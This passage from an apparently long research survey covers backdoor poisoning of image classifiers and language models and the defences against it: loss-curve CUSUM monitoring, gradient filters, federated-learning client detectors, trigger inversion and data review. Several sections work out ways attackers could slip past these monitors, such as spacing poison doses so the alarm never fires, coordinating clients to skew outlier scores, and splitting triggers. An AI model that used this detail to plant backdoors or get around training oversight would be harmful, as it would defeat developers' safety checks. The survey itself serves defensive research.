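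In Pham and colleagues' two-phase attack, the attacker first plants the backdoor while searching for a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. The attacker then trains the model on clean data in small steps, much as a victim might later. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch attack from 99.6% to 1.8%, but the two-phase version stayed at 100%. The method in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* also searches for flat minima, with extra smoothing for the weights that matter most to the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues report high success rates on three small language models after fine-tuning on tasks without the trigger.

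### From gradual to persistent

The two-phase attack shows that the order of the training data can make a large difference, but it starts with poison at full strength and ends with none, the reverse of a gradual introduction. Pham and colleagues tested the attack's parts separately on CIFAR-10. With both phases but no search for a flat minimum, between 23% and 86% of triggered pictures still set off the backdoor after fine-tuning, depending on how the second phase protected it. With the search but no second phase, only 3% did. An attacker who keeps raising the amount of poison until training ends has no clean phase, but could add one.

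Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found that backdoors planted during a model's initial training usually outlasted those planted in its first update. On CIFAR-10, the initial training ran for 80 epochs and the update for five, so the model saw each poisoned picture 16 times as often during initial training. That repetition could explain the difference, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor sits deeper in the model when it is learned over a longer time. Poisoning two or five updates in a row generally made the backdoor last longer, with exceptions, but it also increased the total amount of poison.

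Even when two attacks use the same total amount of poison and their backdoors decay at the same rate, which backdoor looks more durable can depend on when measurement starts. Suppose each dose of poison adds 1 to a backdoor's strength, and the strength decays by 5% a round. An abrupt attack that gives ten doses at once produces a strength of 10. A gradual attack that gives one dose a round for ten rounds produces a strength of about 8.0 after the last dose. If durability is measured from each attack's last dose, the abrupt backdoor takes longer to fall to any given threshold. If both attacks begin in round 1 and are compared in round 10, the abrupt backdoor has already decayed to 6.3, so the gradual one looks more durable.

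Several other differences between experiments could produce an apparent link between gradual poisoning and persistence.

| Possible confounder | Known or likely effect | Controls in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Total dose | A larger dose usually makes the backdoor stronger, but too much can shorten its survival | Cui and colleagues and Pham and colleagues use equal poisoning rates when comparing methods; Kaur and colleagues do not report equal doses |
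| Timing | Late poison has had less time to decay | Kaur and colleagues start both schedules in the same round and count from the end of the attack; Li, Bhagoji and colleagues compare early and late poisoning, with unequal exposure |
| Trigger type | More visible triggers last longer | Kaur and colleagues use the same trigger for both schedules; Li, Bhagoji and colleagues and Pham and colleagues test several |
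| Learning rate | A higher rate in later training speeds up forgetting | Kaur and colleagues use the same settings for both schedules; Li, Bhagoji and colleagues and Pham and colleagues vary the rate after the attack |
| Aggregation rule | It can change which schedule lasts longer | Kaur and colleagues test two rules; the other studies do not use federated learning |

Of these studies, only *STAIN-FL* compares an intermittent schedule with a continuous one, and its main uncontrolled variable is total dose. Its results do not show a consistent advantage for either schedule. The full combination attack lasted longer than the plain split trigger, but it also used more clients and more poisoned updates. Any real difference may also be small if, as Cinà and colleagues' learning curves suggest, a model learns most of a backdoor from the first small step.

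None of these studies compares how fast gradual and abrupt backdoors decay after equal doses, so the claim that gradual introduction makes a backdoor last longer is unproven.

### Training choices that shorten survival

A developer who fine-tunes a model can remove an ordinary backdoor faster by raising the learning rate, but this sometimes makes the model much less accurate on clean data. When Li, Bhagoji and colleagues raised the rate from 0.005 to 0.5, none of their backdoors remained above the 50% threshold after a single update. After 15 updates, accuracy on clean data had fallen from 99% to 91% on digits and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10.

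They mostly avoided this problem by raising the learning rate from zero to a peak of 0.5 and then lowering it back to zero during each update. In most cases, the backdoor still fell below the threshold after one update, and accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on digits and 91% on CIFAR-10. The schedule also worked when the attacker had poisoned several updates in a row. Training for 20 epochs per update instead of five took four times as much computation and had little effect.

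The cost also depends on the dataset. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned models with an ordinary patch backdoor at two learning rates:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Success rate and clean accuracy at 0.005 | Success rate and clean accuracy at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 14.1%, 90.2% | 1.8%, 88.7% |
| German traffic signs | 96.6% | 93.3%, 97.3% | 3.1%, 97.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 89.7% | 6.7%, 73.3% | 10.5%, 51.4% |

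On the traffic signs, the higher rate removed the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. On the ImageNet classes, even the lower rate reduced accuracy by 16 points. Neither rate weakened the two-phase version of the attack on CIFAR-10 or the traffic signs. Both rates are far below the peak of 0.5 in the schedule that Li, Bhagoji and colleagues used, so a schedule like theirs might do better. Nobody seems to have tried one on backdoors designed to last.

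Techniques that preserve a model's earlier skills can also preserve the backdoor. Cui and colleagues mixed clean sentiment data into the second round of fine-tuning, which raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the sentiment task from 81% to 88% but also kept P-Trojan working. A method that freezes some of the weights kept sentiment accuracy at 95%, but the backdoor still worked every time. Accuracy on programming was also only 9.8% with this method, compared with 46% for ordinary fine-tuning with or without the sentiment data.

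Developers can also target the backdoor directly with the extra training. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) describes a defence that plants known backdoors in a language model, then fine-tunes the model to remove them along with any unknown one. The defence reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% across several benchmarks, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original model's.

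## Monitoring the training run for slow change

A developer who notices a backdoor during training can stop the run, remove the suspect data and go back to an earlier checkpoint. An alarm for sudden jumps may not go off if the poisoned data is added in small steps. Factories have a similar problem when machines drift slowly out of adjustment, and engineers have used the cumulative-sum test to detect such drift since the 1950s.

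### Adding up small deviations

The simplest alarm compares each window's average loss with a threshold, without using earlier windows. It catches a large jump almost immediately, but it can miss a small lasting rise for a long time, until noise happens to push a window's average over the threshold. Factory charts that test each measurement separately have the same weakness, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control.

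The cumulative-sum test carries each window's surplus over to the next:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total $S_t$, which starts at zero, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold $h$. Each window $t$ adds $z_t - k$ to the total, where $z_t$ is the number of standard errors by which the window's average loss exceeds its expected clean value. Subtracting the allowance $k$ keeps ordinary noise from accumulating, and defenders usually set it to half the rise they want to catch. Because the total cannot go below zero, a long quiet stretch does not cancel out a later rise.

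The table compares a threshold of three standard errors with a cumulative-sum test that uses $k=0.55$ and $h=5$. It gives the average number of windows before an alarm, assuming that the rise starts at full size and lasts, and that the noise is independent and normal.

| Lasting rise, in standard errors | Threshold on each window | Cumulative-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 741 | about 1,400 |
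| 0.5 | 161 | 47 |
| 1.1 | 35 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The cumulative-sum test detects small rises several times faster than the threshold does, and with fewer false alarms. The threshold is faster for rises of about three standard errors or more. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistics software, puts the cumulative-sum test's advantage at shifts of between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. A defender can easily run both.

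A proof from 1986 shows that no other test has a shorter detection delay at the same rate of false alarms. *SafeDream* (2026) relies on this result when it applies the test to risk scores from chatbot conversations. But the proof concerns a single lasting change between two known conditions, so it does not cover a backdoor introduced gradually.

The last time the test's total was zero also gives a rough starting date for the change. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule to find where a hostile passage begins in a prompt. In a training run, the same rule would suggest which checkpoint to go back to.

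### Ten small steps, added up

In the earlier invented example, an attacker raises the poisoning rate from zero to 1% in ten equal steps. Each step adds 1.1 standard errors to a window's average loss, and training halves the existing excess before the next window. With one step per window and no noise, the test runs as follows.

| Window | $z_t$ | $z_t-k$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
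| 2 | 1.66 | 1.11 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 1.38 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.52 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.59 | 6.15 |

The alarm goes off in the fifth window, when the poisoning rate is 0.5%. Noise would shift the exact window, but the chance of an alarm within ten windows is over 99%. That chance was about 85% for the threshold with a known clean loss, and 3% for the alarm that compares each window with the one before.

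The attacker can get around this by waiting longer between steps. If the steps come ten windows apart, each one raises the loss by 1.1 standard errors in the first window, 0.55 in the second and 0.28 in the third. The total reaches 0.55 in the first window, stays there in the second, drops to 0.28 in the third and is back at zero in the fourth. The model has absorbed each step long before the next one arrives, so the total never gets near 5. The attack now takes about 100 windows and, noise aside, never raises the alarm.

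Lowering $k$ does not help much. With $k$ at 0.2, the total would rise slowly from step to step and peak at about 3, but the defender would have to raise $h$ to about 11 to keep false alarms equally rare.

Even a defender who somehow knew the timing and size of every step would run into a limit. The best test in that case gives each window a weight proportional to its expected rise, and its signal in standard errors is

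$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t z_t^2}$$

For ten widely spaced steps this is about 4.0, which is still detectable. If the attacker spreads the same poison over 100 steps, it falls to 1.3. A model might take longer to absorb poison spread this thinly, in which case more of the rise would remain. But any monitor of aggregate loss will miss poison whose effect is too small or too brief to separate from noise. Going by the earlier estimate, it would probably miss the language-model backdoors of Souly and colleagues on any realistic schedule.

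Few published studies test this method on poisoned training data. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports an attack that evaded a cumulative-sum screen, but the attack was not a backdoor, and the screen examined the data rather than the training loss.

### False alarms and the reference curve

After each false alarm, somebody has to inspect the data and may have to pause an expensive run. SAS describes choosing $h$ and $k$ by the average run length, which is the expected number of samples before an alarm. This number should be large when nothing has changed and small after a shift large enough to matter. In the invented example, the settings above give one false alarm in about 1,400 windows, or 6 million training examples. Raising $h$ from 5 to 8 would reduce that to one in about 40,000 windows. The alarm for the one-step-per-window attack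 would then come only two windows later, in the seventh instead of the fifth.

These figures depend on knowing the clean loss. A factory can aim for a fixed diameter, but training loss drifts even on clean data, so the defender needs a very accurate reference curve of the expected clean loss at each point in the run. In the example, $k$ corresponds to 0.0034 on a loss of about 0.10. A reference that is 0.0069 too low sets off an alarm on clean data after about ten windows. If it is too high by the same amount, the total peaks at about 3.9 and the test misses all ten steps, even when they come one per window.

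A defender may not have an obvious source for a reference curve. A smooth line fitted to the run itself would follow a slow rise, much as the baseline did in the boiling frog attack. A previous run can serve as the reference if its data were clean and the new run uses similar data and settings. The best option is probably to mix trusted examples into the same run and monitor the gap between their loss and the loss on everything else, since drift that affects both largely cancels out. The trusted examples would have to be as hard as the others, and numerous enough to keep the noise down.

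Successive windows are also not fully independent, because they come from the same slowly changing model and often from related data. An unusually hard stretch of text can raise the loss for many windows in a row, much as poison would. A developer could estimate the real false-alarm rate by running the test on several clean runs.

A logged loss is also only as trustworthy as the code that computes it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, raises the concern that training code may be compromised.

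### Looking at single gradients

An example's gradient shows how it would change each weight, which is more detail than the single number given by its loss. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient to filter poisoned examples out of fine-tuning data for language models. It scores each example before training begins, so it does not monitor the run, but it avoids the averaging that hides poisoned examples in the aggregate loss.

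For each example, GradSentry computes the gradient of the loss for the model's last layer, which turns internal features into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gradient is a large matrix, and the method keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns. It then finds the 16 largest singular values, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{16}$, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_j$, and the score is their normalised entropy:

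$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\ln p_j$$

The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With only four directions, shares of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% give a score of 0.51, and shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.92.

Poisoned examples tend to score higher. GradSentry estimates how the scores are distributed over the whole dataset, looks for a low-scoring and a high-scoring peak, and puts the threshold in the valley between them. If it finds no clear valley, it sets the threshold at 0.7. It then discards every example that scores above the threshold.

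Zhao and his co-authors attribute the higher scores to the fact that a poisoned example has to teach two things, the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response. Longer answers may also explain part of the increase. The last layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction. If the loss counts only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, the gradient for a three-token answer has at most three directions, so its score cannot exceed $\ln 3/\ln 16=0.40$. All the tested attacks made the model produce the same sentence fragment with a malicious link, which adds many tokens to a short answer. A backdoor that replaces one short answer with another might be harder to detect this way.

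The main tests used a model with 7 billion parameters, four question-answering datasets and four attacks, with 10% of the data poisoned. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The attack success rate after training was always zero, compared with about 50% to 99.5% without a defence. The number of clean examples lost depended on the dataset. The middle column below is calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

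| Dataset | Clean examples discarded, 10% poison | Clean examples discarded, no poison |
|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 8–10% | 10.64% |
| FreebaseQA | under 0.1% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | about 0.1% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 0.5–0.6% | 0.58% |

GradSentry kept an average of 97.17% of the examples when the data contained no poison. Two older filters that group similar examples kept 79% and 73%. They also had trouble when poisoned examples were very rare or in the majority, whereas GradSentry found all the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%.

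In very large datasets, even a low false-positive rate can flag far more clean documents than there are poisoned ones. A rate of 0.06% would flag about 93,000 clean documents in the largest pretraining run of Souly and colleagues, which had 250 poisoned ones. GradSentry's tests covered only fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues leave pretraining for later work.

The choice of layer also matters. With the best of the middle-layer modules tested, recall was 100%, but the automatic threshold flagged almost the whole dataset. Recall also stayed at 100% when the attacker knew the method and padded the poisoned examples with ordinary text. The experiments did not include an attacker who optimises the examples directly against the score.

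One of the four attacks, "composite", puts different trigger words in different parts of the input, such as the instruction and the question. GradSentry detected it completely, but each poisoned example contained all the trigger words. The experiments did not include training on separate sub-triggers or increasing the amount of poison in steps. Splitting the trigger might make little difference to detection, since the unusual output stays the same and seems to provide most of the signal.

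If GradSentry scores a whole dataset before training, introducing poisoned examples gradually cannot hide them. A gradual schedule might matter if a developer fine-tunes the same model every week on new data. From the second week, the model that computes the gradients may already have learned some of the backdoor, and nobody seems to have checked whether poisoned examples still stand out. The scores from a small weekly batch could also lack two clear peaks, in which case the method would use its fixed threshold of 0.7. The best threshold was about 0.70 for some of the language models tested and 0.80 for others.

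### Grouping the loss by source

A less demanding option is to record the average loss separately for each source of data, such as a supplier, website or contributor. In the invented example, 1% poison raises the aggregate loss by 11 standard errors when it appears at once. If the data come from 20 equally large sources and all the poison is in one of them, that source is 20% poison and its average loss rises by 1.38. A window contains only about 205 of its examples, so the standard error is larger, at 0.028, but the rise is still 49 standard errors. If the poison were added in ten equal steps, each step would raise the source's loss by 4.9 standard errors, enough for a plain threshold to catch nearly every one.

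In general, the signal grows by a factor of the square root of the number of equal sources, here $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. If an attacker can spread the poison evenly over all the sources, however, each source shows a rise of only 2.5 standard errors when the poison starts, and the aggregate shows the change more clearly. Watching 20 curves also produces 20 times as many false alarms unless the defender raises the thresholds.

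An attack that gives each of four sources its own sub-trigger falls in between. Each source then contains a quarter of the poison, and its loss rises by about 12 standard errors if the poison starts abruptly, or 1.2 per step if it is added in ten steps. Grouping the loss by label may work better here, because the sub-triggers all share the target class. With ten classes, the average loss on pictures labelled "bird" rises by about 33 standard errors if the poison starts abruptly, however the attacker splits the trigger or spreads the pictures over sources. The first of ten gradual steps would raise it by about 3.5 standard errors. Grouping by label would not help against attacks with several target classes.

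Language-model data often have no class labels, so a defender would have to cluster the examples by content. Clustering by input could separate examples with different sub-triggers, while clustering by output might keep them together. So far, both ideas are supported only by arithmetic. No published experiment seems to have tested per-source or per-cluster loss on a split or gradually introduced backdoor.

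In the most closely related experiment, Alex and colleagues compared the loss records of single examples, but their test attacks had complete triggers and were in the data from the start. Gradual introduction would complicate the comparison, because an example added at epoch 20 has no record for the first 19 epochs. The defender would need trusted examples added at the same time. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates examples whose loss falls fast early in training, would have a similar problem with examples added late.

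### Client histories in federated learning

In federated learning, the server usually has no reliable training loss to monitor, but it may receive updates from the same clients repeatedly. *FLDetector* (2022) uses this to look for clients whose updates are inconsistent with their earlier ones. It was a response to defences that work only when few clients are malicious.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from the last one and from how the global model has changed since:

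$$\hat g_t=g_{t-1}+H\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_{t-1}$ is the client's last update, $w_t$ and $w_{t-1}$ are the new and old global weights, and $H$ is an estimate of how updates respond to a change in the weights. The server measures the distance between the prediction and the actual update, averages it over several rounds, and checks whether the clients fall into separate groups. If they do, it flags the group with the larger average distances.

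In a model with a single weight $w$, a client whose data favour the value 3 might send $w-3$ as its gradient. At $w=0$ it sends −3. When the global weight moves to 1, the predicted gradient is −3 + 1 = −2, which is what an honest client sends. A client that has switched its target to 5 sends −4, so the prediction error is 2. If it instead moves its target by 0.2 a round, the error is 0.2 each round.

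Honest clients also have errors, because they train on small random batches. If these errors are typically 0.3, the sudden change raises the client's average error over ten rounds to roughly 0.47, while the gradual one raises it to 0.36. Once the target stops moving, neither change produces extra error. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) demonstrated that malicious updates that stay consistent from round to round make FLDetector ineffective.

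Splitting the trigger should make little difference to this prediction. A client that trains on the same sub-trigger in every round has a fixed goal, and its updates follow that goal as consistently as an honest client's do. FLDetector's developers tested it against the distributed backdoor attack with a four-part trigger. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) later found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients, because honest clients with different data also send very different updates. Another 2022 detector, described in *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need*, keeps a long and a short history for each client, and its developers report that it works with up to 47.5% malicious clients.

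*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents a defence called FedMAST, which describes each update by 22 features, such as its length, its direction and how much of it falls in the last layers. FedMAST compares these features with those of other clients' updates in the same round and with a history of accepted updates. It also checks pairs of features together, since an attacker who hides one may distort the other.

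The comparison within a round scores each client by its distance from the median, relative to the typical distance. Coordinated attackers can distort both the median and the typical distance. In an invented example, nine honest clients have values for some feature spread evenly between 0.7 and 1.3, and one malicious client has 1.8, which gives it a score of about 3.4. If four of the ten clients are malicious and all have 1.8, the median moves up, the typical distance more than doubles, and their score falls to about 1.0. This happens whether or not the attackers split the trigger. Sub-triggers could make the malicious updates differ more from one another, so that they are harder to spot as a group of near-copies, but the split version did not consistently do better in the outlier tests discussed earlier.

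For slow change, the most relevant part of FedMAST is a running score of each client's drift. Every time a client appears, the server measures whether its update spreads over more directions than those of other clients, much as GradSentry does for single examples. It then updates the score:

$$D_{\text{new}}=\alpha D_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)s$$

where $s$ is the new measurement and $\alpha$ sets how long the server remembers old ones. The measurement keeps its sign, so random deviations in opposite directions cancel. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the drift is 0.5, the average signed measurement goes from 0 to 0.5. The average size of the measurement, without the sign, only goes from 0.80 to 0.90. With $\alpha=0.9$, the noise in the running score eventually shrinks to 0.23, and the drift stands out by about two standard deviations.

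FedMAST flags a client if its drift is above a fixed minimum and high compared with other clients' drift. Several attackers who drift in the same direction can therefore raise the relative threshold for one another. The comparison with history avoids this if the history comes from before the attack. FedMAST can also build its history during training from updates that look low-risk, adding nothing in suspicious rounds. An attack slow enough to look low-risk could still shift that history.

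Across six backdoor attacks, Subramanian and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 1.51% and an accuracy of 94.84% on the main task. An attack they designed specifically against FedMAST succeeded 100% of the time with plain averaging and 1.53% of the time with FedMAST. This attack hides the size and direction of its changes to selected layers, so the result does not show how well the drift score would work against a backdoor that grows in steps.

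Other recent detectors rely less on a client's past. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that existing methods often misclassify honest clients, and proposes that the server generate its own dataset to distinguish them from malicious ones. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) probe each client's model. The server trains the model for several steps to do worse on ten clean images and measures how it responds. Against six backdoor attacks, this worked nearly as well as methods that use far more clean data. Such a probe has no baseline that a slow attacker can shift, but it may find little early in a gradual attack, when the backdoor is still weak.

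Client histories also take time to build. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, a client appears about once in ten rounds, so five appearances take about 50 rounds. If it picks 100 of 80,000 phones each round, five appearances take about 4,000 rounds, so the method suits a few hospitals better than a large population of phones. The method also needs stable client identifiers, because a client that can rejoin under a new name starts with a clean record. It can't be used with secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates.

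If the server saves checkpoints during training, they can help identify the malicious clients after an attack has succeeded. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* describes a method that starts from an input the finished model gets wrong and uses the checkpoints to work out which clients were responsible. The method identified the malicious clients almost perfectly in all reported experiments, but someone must first find an input that triggers the backdoor.

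## Checking the data and the resulting model

Someone who downloads a finished model has no loss curve to watch and usually can't see the training data. For them, introducing a backdoor gradually matters only if it makes the backdoor harder to find in the finished model. No published study seems to have tested directly whether it does. But researchers have varied how intensively they plant a backdoor and how strong they make its trigger, and both affect detection.

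### Light and heavy training

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in text classifiers and tried to find them with three detectors. Each detector gets the finished model and some clean data, but not the trigger.

Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion, which means searching for a text that could be the trigger. For a suspected target class $y_t$, the detector looks for a text $t$ that minimises

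$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(y_t \mid x\oplus t)\right]$$

where $x\oplus t$ is a clean input from another class with $t$ attached. If some text brings this loss close to zero and sends most inputs to $y_t$, the detector reports a backdoor. The third detector, a meta-classifier, looks only at the weights. Yan and colleagues trained 100 models, half of them with backdoors, and described each layer by five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum of its weights. They then trained a classifier to tell the two halves apart. On a standard benchmark of 140 models, the three detectors recognised between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models and between 83% and 100% of the clean ones.

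One study compared three ways of planting a backdoor. The default method poisoned 3% of the training data and stopped training once the attack success rate reached 70%. Conservative training used the same stopping rule but a 0.5% poisoning rate and a lower learning rate. Aggressive training used a 3% poisoning rate and a higher learning rate, and kept training long after the backdoor worked. In the main experiments, every version had an average attack success rate of at least 74%, and clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95%.

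Two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. In 12 of them, conservative and aggressive training both produced backdoors that were harder to detect than those from default training. A follow-up used two other language models, with a sentence as the trigger and hate speech detection as the task. The table gives the share of backdoored models in this follow-up that each detector recognised.

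| Model and training | DBS | PICCOLO | Meta-classifier | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base, conservative | 17% | 22% | 0% | 96% |
| Electra-Base, default | 55% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Electra-Base, aggressive | 48% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-Large, conservative | 21% | 37% | 89% | 92% |
| RoBERTa-Large, default | 44% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-Large, aggressive | 47% | 57% | 0% | 100% |

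They also ran the meta-classifier on a generative model with a billion parameters. It detected 77% of the default backdoors, 17% of the conservative ones and 7% of the aggressive ones. The results were similar for a clean-label version of the attack, except that the meta-classifier did as well on conservative backdoors as on default ones.

Yan and colleagues explain the two failures differently. After conservative training, the search can still reach the trigger, but the loss there is high, so the detector doesn't flag it as a trigger. In one case the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after default training. That value is hard to reconcile with the success rate. When a two-class model assigns an input to the attacker's class, the loss on that input is below 0.69. Even if only 74% of triggered inputs succeeded, the failures would need an average loss of at least 17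 to bring the mean up to 5.0. Perhaps the plotted loss uses a different scale.

Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and ignore similar texts. The loss is then nearly flat in a wide area around the trigger, so the search has no slope to follow. The weights also end up far from those of the models the meta-classifier was trained on. Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained models to its training set and using a wider range of backdoors to set the thresholds of the inversion methods. Some triggers are easy to find regardless of how the model was trained. For example, DBS did well at all three levels when the trigger was a single rare word in the hate-speech task.

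In all three conditions the poisoned examples were in the data from the start, so conservative training is not the same as introducing the backdoor gradually. Still, the results suggest that an attacker who raises the poisoning rate slowly and stops as soon as the backdoor works may end up with a model like the conservative ones. If the attacker continues at full strength for a long time, the model may look more like the aggressive ones. Detection clearly depends on how thoroughly the model has learned the backdoor, but the effect of the order in which it saw the examples is unknown.

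### Faint triggers

Some detectors examine each input while the model is in use. STRIP blends the input picture with other pictures, and Scale-Up increases its pixel values. If the model keeps giving the same answer, a trigger may be responsible, so the picture gets a high suspicion score.

Researchers often summarise such scores by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of triggered inputs caught against the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one:

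$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{triggered}}>s_{\text{clean}})$$

with ties counting as half. Suppose two triggered pictures score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The triggered picture has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, trained an image classifier with a fully opaque square as the trigger, then attacked it with the square at 70% opacity. The attack success rate fell only from 99.65% to 91.62%, but detection AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 for Scale-Up, which is not much better than guessing, and from 0.99 to 0.80 for STRIP.

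A faint trigger in the training data can also get past filters that look for poisoned examples. Lin and colleagues used a half-transparent square in training and an opaque one in the attack, which succeeded 99.75% of the time. Anti-Backdoor Learning, the defence that isolates examples whose loss falls fast, found only 12.9% of the poisoned examples, compared with 94.6% when the square was opaque in both training and the attack. Lin and colleagues report a similar drop for a filter that looks for outliers in the model's internal features.

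However, faint training triggers made the finished model more likely to be flagged. FeatureRE, a trigger-inversion method for image models, gives each model a score and reports a backdoor if the score is below −0.75. With training triggers of up to 50% opacity, the average score was between −0.80 and −0.93. With more opaque triggers it was above the threshold, and at full opacity it was −0.57, so the detector classified the model as clean. Some of the models that FeatureRE flagged had been trained on triggers so faint that the attack failed.

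An attacker who strengthens the trigger in steps trains the model on a mixture of strengths, whereas the theory of Flynn and colleagues describes a single fixed strength. Lin and colleagues replaced half of the poisoned examples with faint ones, at 10% opacity, and tested the model on triggers of many strengths. The best model trained on a single strength had a success rate of only 10.61% on the triggers it handled worst, compared with between 67% and 93% for models trained on mixtures. Starting with a faint trigger may therefore give the attacker a backdoor that works across a wider range of strengths, although these experiments mixed the two strengths throughout training instead of introducing one after the other.

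### Reading the training data

A defender who has the training data can review it before training begins. If the review covers the whole dataset or a random sample of it, introducing a backdoor gradually does not help hide it, as with the gradient-based filter discussed earlier. If the data arrives in batches, the defender has to keep checking each supplier's data even when the first few batches were clean.

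Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this kind of review on a backdoor with an unusually complex trigger. They fine-tuned language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on those views would help a particular politician. The models refused if the user's views were not extreme or if a different politician would benefit.

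Questioning the finished models hardly worked. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, including asking directly and writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, with 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of auditor knowledge. None of the answers revealed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. When the auditor knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of answers. For three models trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, it succeeded in at most about 3%.

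To check the data, they drew 100 random training conversations from each of the three diluted datasets. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. The last column below gives the expected number of poisoned conversations in a sample of that size.

| Poisoning rate | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among them | Poisoned ones expected in the sample |
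|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3.1 |

The share of flagged conversations that were actually poisoned fell from 71% to 33%. But each sample contained exactly two false alarms, so the monitor may not have become worse. If the samples contained the expected numbers of poisoned and clean conversations, the monitor gave the top rating to 9 of about 22 poisoned ones (41%) and 6 of about 278 clean ones (2.2%). These rates are rough because the counts are small. The 41% may also understate how well the monitor spots harmful examples, since the poisoned data probably included conversations in which the model correctly refuses.

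With a detection rate $r$, a false-alarm rate $f$ and a poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned is

$$\frac{r\varepsilon}{r\varepsilon+f(1-\varepsilon)}$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the estimates above give about 2%. As with the gradient-based filter, false alarms would far outnumber the poisoned documents in a very large pretraining run.

A small sample can also miss the poison altogether. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a sample of 100 has about a 4% chance of containing a poisoned conversation that the monitor flags. With a sample of 10,000, the chance is about 98%, but someone then has to review about 200 false alarms.

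Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. However, a clean dataset would probably also produce about two top ratings per 100 conversations, so the number of flags alone does little to distinguish a poisoned dataset from a clean one. The investigator would have to notice a pattern in the conversations, such as several that encourage violence on behalf of the same politician. Reviewing the whole dataset would make such a pattern much easier to see.

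### Would a sub-trigger look suspicious?

Whether a data check catches a split trigger depends mostly on what the attacker wants the model to output. In the distributed attack on the bird classifier, a frog with one small bar still has the label "bird", so a reviewer who compares pictures with labels can spot the error without noticing the bar. A conversation that encourages violence is alarming whether the user's message contains all of a trigger phrase or a quarter of it. The monitor's instructions didn't mention triggers, and it could have given the top rating because of the response alone.

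Splitting the trigger is more likely to help the attacker when the output looks normal. Suppose 100 poisoned examples all contain the same strange four-word phrase, followed by a plausible but slanted product review. A search for phrases that occur too often might find them. If the attacker instead puts one word of the phrase in each example, each word appears in only 25 examples and may be common in clean text as well. In a clean-label attack, the labels are also correct. Nobody seems to have tested whether human or machine reviewers find examples with sub-triggers harder to spot than examples with the whole trigger.

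An attacker can also avoid using suspicious examples. Lamerton and Roger cite recent work on backdoors that a model learns by generalising from individually harmless examples, and on training data that passes on a trait without mentioning it. A monitor that rates one conversation at a time could miss both.

### Comparing the model with its base

If the backdoor was planted during fine-tuning, a defender who has the model from before fine-tuning can examine what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. The study assumes that the original model is clean and that the defender has the weights of both models, but not the trigger or the poisoned data.

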